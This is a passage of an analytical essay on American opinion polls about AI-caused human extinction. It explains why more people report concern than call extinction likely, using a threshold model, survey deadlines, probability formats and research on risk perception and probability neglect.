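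According to the published figures, 13% of people answered zero and another 37% answered at most 15%, so the lower half averaged no more than about 11%. For the overall mean to be 26%, the upper half must have averaged at least about 41%. In their report on the survey, *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023), Elsey and Moss warned that the mean could mislead and recommended showing the whole distribution.

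Taken at face value, the public's median estimate is higher than that of AI researchers, which the report put at around 5–10%. But an estimated 68% of adults worried about AI only a little or not at all from day to day. Since at least half of adults gave extinction a 15% chance or more, at least 18% must have done so while worrying little.

### Ten invented people

An invented example shows how a large share of people can be concerned about extinction while a small share call it likely. Suppose ten people estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and their answers are 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 80 percent. The mean is 25.7%, the median is 15% and the most common answer is 1%, much as in the real survey.

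Now suppose that each person becomes concerned once the chance reaches 5%, and calls extinction "likely" only if the chance is above 50%. Seven of the ten are concerned, and two call it likely. One pollster reports that 70% of people are concerned about extinction from AI, and another that only 20% think it likely, even though nobody has contradicted themselves or changed their mind.

The 50-point gap comes from the five people who answered 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent. They think the danger is large enough to be concerned about but too small to call likely. On this model, the gap is the share of people whose estimates are between the two cut-offs, and it doesn't show whether they are confused.

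The gap can also be very different for the same ten people if the likelihood question has a different deadline. Suppose each of them thinks the danger is the same every year. The person who answered 80% by 2100 would then put the chance at about 65% for the next 50 years and 19% for the next 10, while the person who answered 60% would give about 45% and 11%. Concern questions usually have no deadline, so seven people would still be concerned whichever deadline the likelihood question used.

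| Deadline in the likelihood question | Concerned | Call it likely | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7 | 0 | 70 |
| 50 years | 7 | 1 | 60 |
| 2100 | 7 | 2 | 50 |
| None | 7 | 9 | −20 |

The last row is extreme because it counts even the people who answered 1%, who would need to look more than 5,000 years ahead before extinction became likely. Few respondents can be thinking that far ahead. Still, the direction fits the real polls. In 2025, 53% of respondents to the Yahoo/YouGov question with no deadline called the destruction of humanity likely, a few months after 43% told YouGov they were concerned about extinction.

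### What the threshold model assumes

The explanation assumes that each person has an estimate in mind, which determines their answers to both questions. It also assumes that everyone has the same two cut-offs, with a lower one for concern, and that both questions are about the same outcome. Quinnipiac's "threaten human survival" and a question about extinction don't meet that last condition.

People almost certainly don't share the same cut-offs, given how differently they interpret "likely". They presumably differ at least as much in how large a danger has to be before it concerns them. But the model still explains the gap if each person has their own pair of cut-offs. As long as most people's cut-off for concern is the lower of the two, more people will be concerned about extinction than will think it is likely.

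The 5% cut-off was only an example, and the real one may have been higher. In April 2023, about 53% of people with an opinion told YouGov they were concerned about extinction. Two months later, half of adults gave Rethink Priorities an estimate of 15% or more. If the two samples held similar views and concern depended only on the estimate, the typical cut-off was around 15%. Quinnipiac's 73% would suggest a lower cut-off, which makes sense because its question was about a weaker claim.

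Testing the model requires answers from the same people, rather than totals from separate polls. Each person would estimate the chance of extinction as a percentage, say how likely they think it is and say how concerned they are, with the same outcome and deadline in every question. If the model is right, the share concerned should rise steadily with the percentage. If people who answered 1% were as concerned as people who answered 40%, the model would be wrong, because their estimates would not be what made them concerned.

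It would also count against the model if many people called extinction likely without being concerned about it. Even if cut-offs vary from person to person, the model allows this only when someone needs a higher chance to become concerned than to say "likely". A few such answers would not be surprising, since some respondents misread questions or click at random. A large share would require an explanation other than the estimated chance, such as indifference or a belief that nothing can be done.

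An experiment could give a random half of respondents an argument that extinction is less likely than they thought. If their percentage estimates fell but their concern did not, estimates and concern would be less closely connected than the model requires.

### Comparing 15% with "not at all likely"

The median of 15% is for extinction within about 77 years, while Rethink Priorities' survey of April 2023 asked about the next 10 years. In that survey, an estimated 66% of adults said extinction from AI was "not at all likely", which seems hard to reconcile with the median if the different deadlines are overlooked. Elsey and Moss mentioned the 66% figure in their June report without repeating its deadline.

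The deadline explains much of the difference. When Rethink Priorities asked the April respondents about the next 50 years, the share who said "not at all likely" fell from 66% to 46%. That 20-point drop is a reasonable estimate of the effect of the longer period. For someone who thinks the danger is the same every year, a 15% chance by 2100 is about a 2% chance within 10 years, which many people would describe as "not at all likely".

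The 46% who chose "not at all likely" are harder to explain this way. If the April and June samples held the same views, and the people with the lowest estimates chose that answer, some of them must have had estimates for 2100 of nearly 15%, equivalent to about 10% over 50 years. Only 13% of adults gave an estimate of exactly zero in June, so about a third of the public would have chosen "not at all likely" for a chance they put above zero.

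A change of opinion between April and June is an unlikely explanation. Rethink Priorities asked about everyday worry in both months, and the answers were nearly the same. A randomly chosen adult from June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one from April, where 50% would mean no change.

The remaining explanation is the difference in response scale. Some people who would say "not at all likely" in words seem to give 5 or 10 percent when a pollster asks for a number. Either they use the phrase loosely, or they give numbers higher than they believe. The June survey also showed respondents a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which may have raised their estimates if they read it first. The two surveys can't show whether the words or the numbers are closer to what people think.

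### Rounding, and "50" as a way of saying "no idea"

In surveys that ask for probabilities, most answers are multiples of 5, and 0, 50 and 100 are especially common. Someone who answers 10% may mean anything from about 5 to 15, so a small change in the median between two surveys could be due to rounding alone.

An answer of 50% is ambiguous in another way. Some people mean that the outcome is as likely as not, while others mean that they have no idea. Researchers call the resulting excess of 50s the fifty-fifty blip. In the invented example, if the pollster left out the 50% answer because that person meant "no idea", the mean would fall from 25.7% to 23% and the median from 15% to 10%.

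The cluster of answers at 50% also affects the share of people a pollster reports as thinking extinction "likely". If the pollster counts answers of "at least 50%" instead of "more than 50%", that share grows by everyone who answered 50%, including people who meant only that they didn't know.

Using words instead of numbers doesn't solve this problem. In an experiment with 1,202 participants, Mandel and Irwin (2023) presented probabilities as words, numbers or both, and checked how well people's interpretations matched an official scheme. When numbers were included, people agreed with the scheme more, distinguished better between low and high probabilities, and were less prone to the fifty-fifty blip than with words alone. This favours percentages, but the experiment tested how people understand probabilities stated by someone else, and putting a number on one's own vague belief about the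 end of humanity is harder.

### Chances below 1%

Percentage estimates are least reliable for very small chances. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in 10,000 would have to answer 0.01%, and few people think in such numbers. Many will say 1%, which is a hundred times too high, or zero, which implies that extinction is impossible.

Respondents who answer 1% when they mean something much smaller hardly raise the mean. If a third of respondents answered 1% and all of them meant one in a million, correcting their answers would lower the mean by a third of a percentage point. The mean would fall much more if people who answered 5%, 10% or 15% also meant something tiny, and one experiment suggests that some of them do.

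The experiment was part of a project by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity for specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute also surveyed 912 members of the public alongside the tournament. The respondents were college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States, according to a post Bridget Williams wrote with the institute, so they don't represent American adults.

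When asked for a percentage, these graduates gave a median chance of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and 5% for extinction from any cause. The institute then questioned the same group in a different format. It showed them ten known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X".

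The median for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of about 600,000. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. By contrast, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that four months of argument in the tournament had not materially moved either the specialists or the superforecasters towards the other side's view.

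The new format introduced "1 in X" odds and added a list of examples. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about which change mattered more. One thought that people associate percentages with everyday chances between 1% and 99%, and "1 in X" with lotteries. Another thought the effect came mostly from showing people so many tiny probabilities, and suggested testing the two changes separately. One group would see the rare events as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%, and another would see "1 in X" with only common events, such as a die landing on five.

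A later test by the institute suggests that the examples strongly influenced people's answers. Ezra Karger, its research director, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that when the researchers removed the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may be bad at judging small chances, or they may have chosen the lowest option to mean "as unlikely as anything you can name" rather than to give an estimate.

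Examples of known probabilities can also help. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million, then 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. Karger said the answer was around 1 in 50,000. Records of deaths from stings make it possible to check that the second guess was more accurate, but no record could show whether 2% or 1 in 30 million is closer to the truth about extinction.

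Karger also recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%, which is also the median in the Rethink Priorities survey. Khan meant this as a low number, but someone else could give the same answer as a warning, so the estimate alone doesn't show whether a person is alarmed.

### How far the medians disagree

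The table shows the medians from this experiment alongside those from the two American surveys of 2023.

| Survey | Respondents | Period | Format | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | 912 college graduates | By 2100 | Percentage | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, follow-up | Same group | By 2100 | "1 in X", with examples | 1 in 30 million |
| Public First, March 2023 | 2,052 Americans | Next 100 years | Choice of six percentages | 1% |
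| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | 2,407 American adults | By 2100 | Percentage | 15% |

Even without the "1 in X" result, the highest median is 15 times the lowest. The format doesn't explain all of this difference, because the samples differ and chatbots made AI much more prominent between 2022 and mid-2023. But anyone who cites 15% as what Americans believe should explain why they prefer it to 1%. Elsey and Moss expected that answers could be very sensitive to how pollsters ask the question and which options they offer.

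This is a serious problem for claims about the size of the number, but a much smaller one for the threshold model. The model depends on people differing in how likely they think extinction is, and on their becoming concerned at a lower probability than the one they would call "likely". It doesn't depend on the numbers being right. If every estimate and both cut-offs in the invented example were a thousand times smaller, seven people would still be concerned and two would still call extinction likely.

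### The lack of a newer estimate

No American survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked a representative sample for the percentage chance of extinction from AI, as Rethink Priorities did in June 2023. Rethink Priorities' report on a British survey from the summer of 2024 still cited its American median of 15% and suggested asking such questions again in both countries. The 15% therefore predates three years of rapid progress in AI. YouGov's concern figure was about the same in spring 2026 as in April 2023, which is weak evidence that the median hasn't moved much either.

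The closest recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and included experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its most extreme question was about AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period, which falls well short of extinction. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

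According to the institute's summary, the public saw a 35% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, a much milder event than extinction. Experts put the chance at 62% and superforecasters at 70%. The public was therefore less pessimistic than both groups about this smaller disaster, but the American median for extinction in 2023 was higher than the usual estimates from AI researchers.

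The public's 35% is also only a little over twice the 15% that Rethink Priorities found for human extinction. The surveys had different samples and dates, and the extinction question covered an extra 50 years. Even so, an accident that kills 50 people should be far more likely than one that kills eight billion. The small difference suggests that when people estimate the chance of an AI disaster, they take too little account of how extreme it would be.

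## A poll that asked the same people both questions

Most comparisons between concern about extinction and belief that it is likely use different samples for the two questions. In its poll of 7–11 April 2023, YouGov asked the same 1,000 American adult citizens how concerned they were about nine possible causes of human extinction and how likely they thought each one was to cause it. For AI, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that it would end the human race, and 44% thought this was very or somewhat likely.

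### The order of the questions

YouGov first asked how likely humanity was to go extinct from any cause within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years, and how concerned people were about that happening. It then named possible causes, using a list based partly on an earlier poll in which people had suggested their own. For each cause, it asked how likely extinction was and then how concerned people were, but it skipped the second question for anyone who had answered "impossible" to the first.

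For AI, 10% answered "impossible", an option YouGov included so that nobody had to accept that AI could end humanity before saying how they felt about it. Those people still count in the total. AI Impacts lists 46% as concerned and 47% as not concerned. The 47% must include those who said "impossible", because the three figures would otherwise add up to 103%. So about 37% didn't rule out extinction by AI but weren't concerned about it, and about 7% gave no opinion.

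Asking about likelihood first could have made the two sets of answers more alike. Someone who has just called extinction "somewhat likely" may feel awkward saying they are "not at all concerned". But YouGov's larger poll of 3 April, which didn't ask how likely extinction was, also found 46% concerned, so the order probably made little difference to the share who said they were concerned about AI.

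### Concern and likelihood for nine causes

YouGov's article on the poll gives the share of people concerned about each of the nine outcomes, but the share who called the outcome likely for only six. The likelihood figures for a pandemic, climate change and an asteroid come from 98 Rock's *1000 people were asked what will end humanity. Heres the breakdown* (2023), a radio station's summary whose other six likelihood figures match YouGov's. All figures are combined shares, in percentages. A negative gap means more people called the outcome likely than were concerned about it.

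| Cause | Concerned | Call it likely | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66 | 70 | −4 |
| World war | 66 | 67 | −1 |
| Pandemic | 53 | 56 | −3 |
| Climate change | 52 | 53 | −1 |
| AI | 46 | 44 | 2 |
| Act of God | 42 | 62 | −20 |
| Asteroid | 37 | 50 | −13 |
| Global inability to have children | 31 | 36 | −5 |
| Alien invasion | 25 | 25 | 0 |

AI is the only cause of extinction that more people were concerned about than thought likely, and the two-point difference could easily be chance. The split between "very" and "somewhat" was also similar for both questions. Elsey and Moss report that 17% called extinction by AI very likely and 27% somewhat likely, while 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned.

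The 20-point difference for an act of God is much too large to be due to chance. At least a fifth of adults thought God was likely to end the human race but didn't say they were concerned about it. Some may expect the end of the world described in the Bible and look forward to it, or think it isn't people's place to prevent it.

The result for asteroids probably has a different explanation. The question had no deadline, and a person can believe that a huge asteroid will hit the Earth one day, perhaps in tens of millions of years, without being concerned about it now. AI ranked seventh of the nine causes for likelihood but fifth for concern, moving ahead of both asteroids and acts of God, perhaps because people think any danger from AI would come soon.

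The likelihood column adds up to 463%, so people called between four and five causes of extinction likely on average. Some of the causes overlap, since a world war could be nuclear and an act of God could take almost any form. Even without world war and acts of God, people called more than three of the remaining seven likely on average. Because humanity can go extinct only once, no more than one of the seven can have a better than even chance of being the cause, unless several disasters combine.

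Many people must therefore have used "somewhat likely" to mean something like "this could well happen". Few people's estimates would then fall between the threshold model's two cut-offs, which would help explain why the gap is so small.

### One outcome, two deadlines

The questions about extinction from any cause test the effect of the deadline more cleanly than a comparison between separate polls, because the people, the outcome and the concern question are the same. Of the 1,000 respondents, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race. That is 25 points more than the 18% who thought it at least somewhat likely within the next decade, but 8 points less than the 51% who thought it at least somewhat likely within the next millennium.

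The article gives no figure for the next 100 years. If people answered consistently, that figure must be between 18% and 51%, so it is unclear whether belief in extinction within a century was more or less common than concern. For the longest period, a million years, 98 Rock reports that 18% thought humans would still be around, which presumably means they called extinction within that time unlikely.

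Sixteen percent of respondents were unsure about the next decade, the shortest period in the poll, and 19% were unsure about the next millennium. Excluding unsure respondents would raise the two shares to about 21% and 63%.

### Younger and older adults

Among adults under 30, 62% were concerned about extinction from any cause, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over. In the younger group, 30% thought extinction was at least somewhat likely within a decade, compared with 13% of the older group. YouGov concluded that the age groups differed more in concern than in perceived likelihood.

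That is true in percentage points, since the age groups differ by 33 points on concern and 17 on likelihood. But as a ratio the difference in likelihood is slightly larger, because 30% is 2.3 times 13% while 62% is 2.1 times 29%. The longer periods support YouGov's conclusion better, because the age groups' views on likelihood were closer together for those periods. They are also the fairer comparison, because the concern question had no deadline. Young people's greater concern therefore can't come entirely from thinking extinction more likely.

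One possible reason is that young people have more of their lives ahead of them, while a 70-year-old who expects a catastrophe in 2080 doesn't expect to live to see it. However, YouGov found no age difference in concern about nuclear weapons or world war. The explanation could still hold if people of all ages think war could kill them next week but see AI as a danger for later in the century.

Another possibility is that young people are more willing to say they are concerned about many kinds of threats. The age difference was about as large for alien invasion, asteroids and a global inability to have children as it was for AI, and young people are unlikely to know more about aliens than older people do. If so, the concern question is a poor way to find out whether young people have a different view of AI in particular.

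The age groups also seem to differ in what they believe about AI. In their survey later that week, Elsey and Moss found that people were less inclined to see extinction from AI as at all likely the older they were. A pollster comparing young and old would find a difference with either question, but its size would depend on which question they asked, so neither can replace the other.

### Why named causes produced more concern than extinction itself

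Fewer respondents were concerned about human extinction in general (43%) than about nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic, climate change or AI causing it. But 83% were concerned about at least one of the nine causes, so at least 40% of adults were concerned about a particular cause of extinction but hadn't said they were concerned about extinction in general.

YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy and suggested that mentioning a cause makes people more likely to express concern. The filter can't have caused this, since it could only have reduced concern about named causes. If people were only describing their feelings, though, their answers weren't a fallacy.

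The answers about likelihood are harder to reconcile. While 70% of respondents thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to end humanity, only 51% thought extinction from any cause was at least somewhat likely in the next thousand years. The nuclear question had no time limit, so the answers don't strictly conflict. But that would explain the gap only if about a fifth of Americans expected nuclear weapons to end humanity after the year 3023, which seems unlikely. Naming a cause probably made extinction seem more likely as well as more worrying.

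Question order could also have produced the pattern. People answered the general question early, before YouGov had mentioned any causes, and many had perhaps never thought about human extinction. By the time they reached the named causes, they had considered it several times. If YouGov had asked the general question last, someone who had just said they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity would probably also have said they were concerned about humanity ending.

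If vivid examples inflate concern, the 46% figure overstates how many people are concerned about AI. If people instead hadn't thought about the subject when they answered the general question, the 43% is too low and the 46% may be accurate. YouGov could find out which explanation is right by asking the general question last for a random half of the sample.

The 2026 polls offer a little evidence that question order isn't the whole explanation. YouGov asked about "a technology" and about AI in separate samples, so nobody answered the general question before the specific one, and concern about AI was still slightly higher. But that difference could be chance, and it is much smaller than the 23-point gap between nuclear weapons and extinction in general.

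One respondent in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes, including alien invasion, and these people made up more than a fifth of those concerned about AI. They may be anxious by nature, or they may have given the same answer for every cause. But general anxiety can't explain why frequent users of AI tools were 26 points more concerned about AI than people who never use them, because they were only one point more concerned about nuclear weapons.

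### Whether the concerned are the people who think it likely

For AI, 46% were concerned about extinction and 44% thought it likely, but these similar totals don't show that the same people gave both answers. Everyone who thought extinction likely could also have been concerned, leaving just 2% who were concerned without thinking it likely. It is also possible that nobody gave both answers, since 10% said extinction was "impossible" and the other 90% could split exactly into the 46% who were concerned and the 44% who thought it likely.

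The second extreme is implausible, but many levels of overlap between the two are possible. If the answers were unrelated among people who didn't say "impossible", about 22% of the sample would have been concerned and thought extinction likely, 24% would have been concerned without thinking it likely, and 22% would have thought it likely without being concerned. Nearly half the sample would then have held one view without the other, and the published gap would still be two points.

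A cross-tabulation would show how many people gave each combination of answers, but no American survey appears to have published one for concern about extinction from AI and belief that it is likely. The nearest evidence is from Elsey and Moss, who found a link between expecting extinction from AI and everyday worry about AI, which suggests that the two answers are related. Everyday worry isn't the same as concern about extinction, though, and their regression doesn't show how many people gave one answer without the other.

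The AI Policy Institute's YouGov poll of July 2023 also asked the same voters about concern and likelihood. According to AI Impacts, 24% were extremely concerned about AI as a "threat to the existence of the human race", 19% were very concerned, 33% were somewhat concerned and 18% were not at all concerned. The share who thought it likely that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe was ten points higher than the share concerned, whether or not "somewhat" answers are counted.

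That difference is weak evidence about whether people worry about things they don't expect, because a catastrophic event could fall far short of killing everyone. A person could think an AI-caused disaster is very likely and extinction is impossible. As with YouGov's April poll, only totals are available.

The July figures show that measured concern can depend on the answer scale as much as measured likelihood does. Three of the four answers listed express at least some concern, and 76% of voters chose one of them. Three months earlier, when YouGov's scale had two such answers and two expressing little or no concern, the share was 46%. Public alarm may have grown a little between April and July, but the share was 43% when YouGov asked its question again that November. Much of the 30-point difference therefore probably comes from the wording and the scale.

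Repeating the nine-cause poll now would be especially useful for understanding the political divide. YouGov found that liberals have become much more concerned since 2023, and a new poll would show whether they also think extinction is more likely than they did then.

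## Whether it makes sense to worry about an outcome one thinks unlikely

A person can reasonably be very concerned about AI ending humanity even if they think it unlikely. How much concern a danger merits depends on how bad the outcome would be as well as how likely it is, and human extinction would be extremely bad.

### The expected loss at 5%

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Anyone who put the chance of extinction at 5% would naturally tell a pollster that it was unlikely. But the United States has about 340 million people, so a 5% chance of losing all of them is an expected loss of 17 million lives, more than five times the number of Americans who die in a normal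 year.

The 17 million figure is a way to compare a small chance of a huge loss with smaller, more certain losses. It isn't a forecast, since in this example either everyone dies or nobody does.

Homeowners make a similar comparison when they buy insurance. Suppose a $400,000 house has a 1 in 500 chance of burning down this year. The expected loss is $800, but many owners would pay more than that for insurance, even though they don't expect a fire, because losing the house would ruin them.

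The comparison with fire insurance supports taking precautions better than it supports feeling anxious. A homeowner with a good policy can stop thinking about fires, but no insurance could compensate anyone for extinction. If "concerned" means "I think somebody should be dealing with this", a 5% chance is ample reason to be concerned. It is a weaker reason to feel anxious, since anxiety doesn't make anyone safer.

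Most people agree that extinction would be very bad, but how bad depends on whose lives they count. If the chance of extinction is 5%, even someone who cares only about their own survival faces a 5% chance of death, which would alarm most patients before an operation. The expected loss is about 400 million lives if they count everyone alive today, and far more if they also count future generations.

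The argument's weak point is the probability it uses. At 15%, the median estimate in Rethink Priorities' American survey, the expected loss is 51 million American lives. At 1 in 30 million, the median the Forecasting Research Institute obtained with a different format, it is about 11 lives. The argument shows that "concerned" and "unlikely" are compatible answers, but whether a particular person's concern is proportionate depends on the probability they assign, which pollsters rarely ask for and people find hard to give.

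### Whether people consider the odds

People may also be concerned about an outcome without considering how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this "probability neglect". In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argued that when people feel strong emotions, they focus on how bad an outcome would be and think too little about how likely it is. If that explains concern about AI, people who put the chance of extinction at one in a million might be about as concerned as people who put it at one in five.

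Sunstein cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which participants stated how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The median offer to avoid losing $20 rose from $1 at a 1% chance to $18 at a 99% chance, while the median offer to avoid the shock rose only from $7 to $10.

Sunstein's own experiment gave weaker support. He asked 83 law students for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000, and the description of the cancer was either plain or gruesome. The larger risk raised the average offer by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the gruesome one. Sunstein had predicted this pattern, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Even with the plain description, students offered less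 than three times as much to remove ten times the risk, so people may find small probabilities hard to judge whether or not they are frightened.

Polls about AI count against the strongest version of this explanation. Extinction came last among the harms in YouGov's spring 2026 survey, and many people in YouGov's second April 2023 poll weren't concerned about AI extinction even though they didn't rule it out.

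In a milder and more plausible version, people ignore a danger until it seems worth noticing, then react to it in much the same way whatever the odds. Sunstein describes research in which people treated risks below some threshold as zero, but would pay far more than the expected loss to insure against risks above it. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports a similar split in an experiment with large sums at stake, where many participants would pay nothing to insure against very unlikely losses and others would pay surprisingly large amounts. If concern about AI works like this, two people with nearly the same estimate of the risk could give opposite answers when asked whether they are concerned.

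People who ignore the odds can still end up with a sensible level of concern. Someone who would be equally concerned about a 5% and a 0.0001% chance of extinction is making a mistake, but the mistake does no harm here if the chance really is 5%.

Sunstein also accepts that focusing on the worst case may be reasonable when nobody can assign it a probability. This is arguably true of extinction from AI, since there are no past cases from which to estimate one. But nearly every course of action has a conceivable worst case, including giving up a technology that might have cured diseases or prevented some other catastrophe.

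Sunstein argued in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, a magazine essay, that people can underreact to looming disasters as well as overreact, and that they are more likely to protect themselves if reminded of cases that went badly. AI has never wiped out a species, so people have no such reminder, and some may be less concerned than their own estimates warrant.

### Where concern should stop

If an outcome is bad enough to justify concern at a probability of 5%, it might also justify concern at one in a trillion. The same argument might seem to support the quarter of Americans who told YouGov in April 2023 that they were concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity. An argument that justified concern about every imaginable catastrophe would be little help in deciding which ones to be concerned about.

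If the number of lives at stake is finite, a low enough probability makes the expected loss small. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone now alive is an expected loss of less than one hundredth of a life. The problem is harder for people who also count a practically endless number of future lives. They must either let tiny probabilities dominate their decisions or ignore chances below some cut-off, and any cut-off looks arbitrary.

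Sunstein argues that individuals may sensibly treat a very low chance as zero, because they lack the information to make fine distinctions between small risks. Governments should be more careful. A person can ignore a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, but if 200 million people each face it, about 400 of them will die.

A cut-off can also mislead when people face the same small chance again and again. Sunstein cites a study in which 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt if the chance of being killed was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 40,000 trips, that adds up to about 1%. A small yearly chance of extinction would also add up over many years.

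The objection doesn't apply to someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, because one in twenty isn't a tiny probability. It matters more for people whose considered estimate is one in many millions. They can still call themselves concerned, but the expected-loss argument does little to justify their concern.

### Worry and judged risk as separate responses

In the threshold model from the ten-person example, a person's estimate determines how concerned they are. Psychologists have tested a related idea for other dangers by asking people how large they think a risk is and how much they worry about it.

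The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found only a weak correlation between worry and perceived risk, even when both questions were about the same hazard. In *Worry and Risk Perception* (1998), he suggested that rating a risk calls for a more intellectual judgment, while worry tends to be an emotional reaction.

A Canadian survey found a somewhat closer link between perceived risk and worry. In winter 2004, interviewers telephoned 1,503 adults and asked them to rate five hazards from 1 to 4, both for the risk to their own health and for how much they worried. The order of the two ratings varied. In *A Multi-Method, Multi-Hazard Approach to Explore the Uniqueness of Terrorism Risk Perceptions*, Lee, Lemyre and Krewski (2010) reported that the two ratings correlated at 0.50 for climate change, 0.42 for terrorism, 0.40 for motor vehicles, 0.37 for cell phones and 0.28 for recreational physical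 activity.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that is associated with the other. That share was 25% for climate change, 18% for terrorism and 8% for physical activity, so most of the variation in worry was unrelated to how large a risk people saw. Some of that unrelated variation was probably noise, because people don't answer single questions on a four-point scale very consistently.

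Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argued in *Risk as Feelings* that people judge a risk mainly by how likely and how severe the outcome is, while their feelings also depend on how vividly they can imagine it, how soon it might happen and whether they have experienced anything like it. In experiments they reviewed, researchers measured the heart rate and skin conductance of volunteers waiting for a possible electric shock. Volunteers reacted more strongly when they expected a stronger shock, but the stated probability made no difference unless it was zero. Loewenstein and colleagues concluded that fear and worry may respond to the possibility of harm more than to its probability.

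They also asked 115 students to imagine being in a taxi with a drunk driver, where the only alternative was a five-mile walk. The students rated how worried they would feel and how likely they would be to get out, then predicted both answers for the average student. Students who thought they would worry more than average also thought they would be more likely than average to get out, with a correlation of 0.58 between the two differences. The study supports a link between worry and behaviour, but the students only imagined the ride, and the study didn't measure how dangerous they thought it was.

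*Risk perceptions of COVID-19 in Beijing*, a survey, treated probability and severity separately and used a regression to see which beliefs went with worry. The perceived impact of the disease on individuals was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.47. The coefficient for the perceived probability of infection was −0.05, so people who thought infection more likely worried very slightly less. The researchers suggested that familiarity with the virus had made some people less anxious.

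In *Determinants of Priority for Risk Reduction*, however, Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther (2000) surveyed 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 non-experts about a range of risks, and found that worry depended largely on how probable people thought the harm was. Together, the studies suggest that people usually worry more about harms they think more likely, but the relationship is loose. High concern about AI in a poll is therefore some evidence that people think extinction is possible, but poor evidence of how likely they think it is.

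Some hazards frighten people more than their death tolls would suggest. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues traced this to dread, which people feel about hazards that seem catastrophic and beyond their control, and to unfamiliarity, which covers hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. Extinction from AI would presumably rate high on both, so on this account it should cause more concern than a familiar danger with the same odds.

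Sunstein describes an experiment in which people saw a greater threat from nuclear waste, which tends to cause outrage, than from radon, a natural gas that seeps into homes, even though the risks were identical. Changing the source from radon to nuclear waste raised the perceived threat almost as much as making the risk 4,000 times greater.

In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, Sjöberg (2002) doubted that dread explains as much as Slovic claimed. He argued that Slovic's factors account for only about 20% of the differences between individuals, and that people probably feel dread because they see a large risk, rather than the reverse. If he is right, a person who dreads AI may do so because they already think it dangerous. Sjöberg also concluded that once the probability of an accident passes a quite low threshold, people's view of the risk depends mostly on how severe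 the consequences would be. That is consistent with the threshold model, provided the cut-off for concern is low.

### People who expect extinction but aren't concerned

Some people think an outcome is likely but don't worry about it. Many answered this way about an act of God in YouGov's April 2023 poll. The expected-loss argument implies that they should be very concerned, unless they reject one of its premises.

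Religious people may not think the end of the world would be bad. The psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed 1,409 religiously diverse Americans. About a third agreed that the world would end in their lifetime, according to UC Irvine. That share may not match the country as a whole. Among Christian groups, evangelical Protestants believed most strongly that the end was near and felt most positive about it, according to a summary on longform.social. Billet told DW that people who expect to play a part in the apocalypse, and a utopia afterwards, can tolerate threats that distress others.

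Who people think will cause the end also matters. Vice reported that participants who expected humans to cause it, for example through nuclear war or runaway technology, were more likely to see current threats as urgent. Those who thought God controlled it were less likely to support extreme action. Since people build AI, religious expectation should lead fewer people to believe in extinction without worrying about it when the cause is AI than when it is an act of God. YouGov's totals fit this, because about as many people were concerned about AI as thought it likely to end humanity.

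A fatalist might agree that extinction would be terrible but see no point in worrying about something they can't prevent. In the Canadian survey, people who felt they had more personal control over terrorism and climate change worried slightly more about them (correlations of 0.11 and 0.13), although Lee and colleagues had predicted the reverse. For cell phones, people who felt more in control worried slightly less. Fatalism may reduce concern about AI, but this evidence suggests that the effect would be small.

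When a survey asks how likely extinction is without giving a deadline, distance in time is probably a better explanation for a lack of worry. It may also explain why few people worry about asteroids. The expected-loss argument would still apply to someone who expects extinction in a thousand years if they cared about the people alive then, so someone who expects this and doesn't worry is rejecting the idea that those deaths should concern them now.

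Pollsters could find out how common each reason is by asking people who call extinction likely why they aren't concerned, if they say they aren't. No American survey appears to have done this for AI.

### How nuclear war compares

Nuclear war is a useful comparison because YouGov asked Americans in one survey both whether they thought it likely and whether it concerned them. Of 1,148 adult citizens surveyed between 30 October and 2 November 2025, 46% said the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within 10 years, and 37% said it was not. However, 65% were very or somewhat concerned about personally experiencing a nuclear war, so at least 19% were concerned without calling one likely within 10 years.

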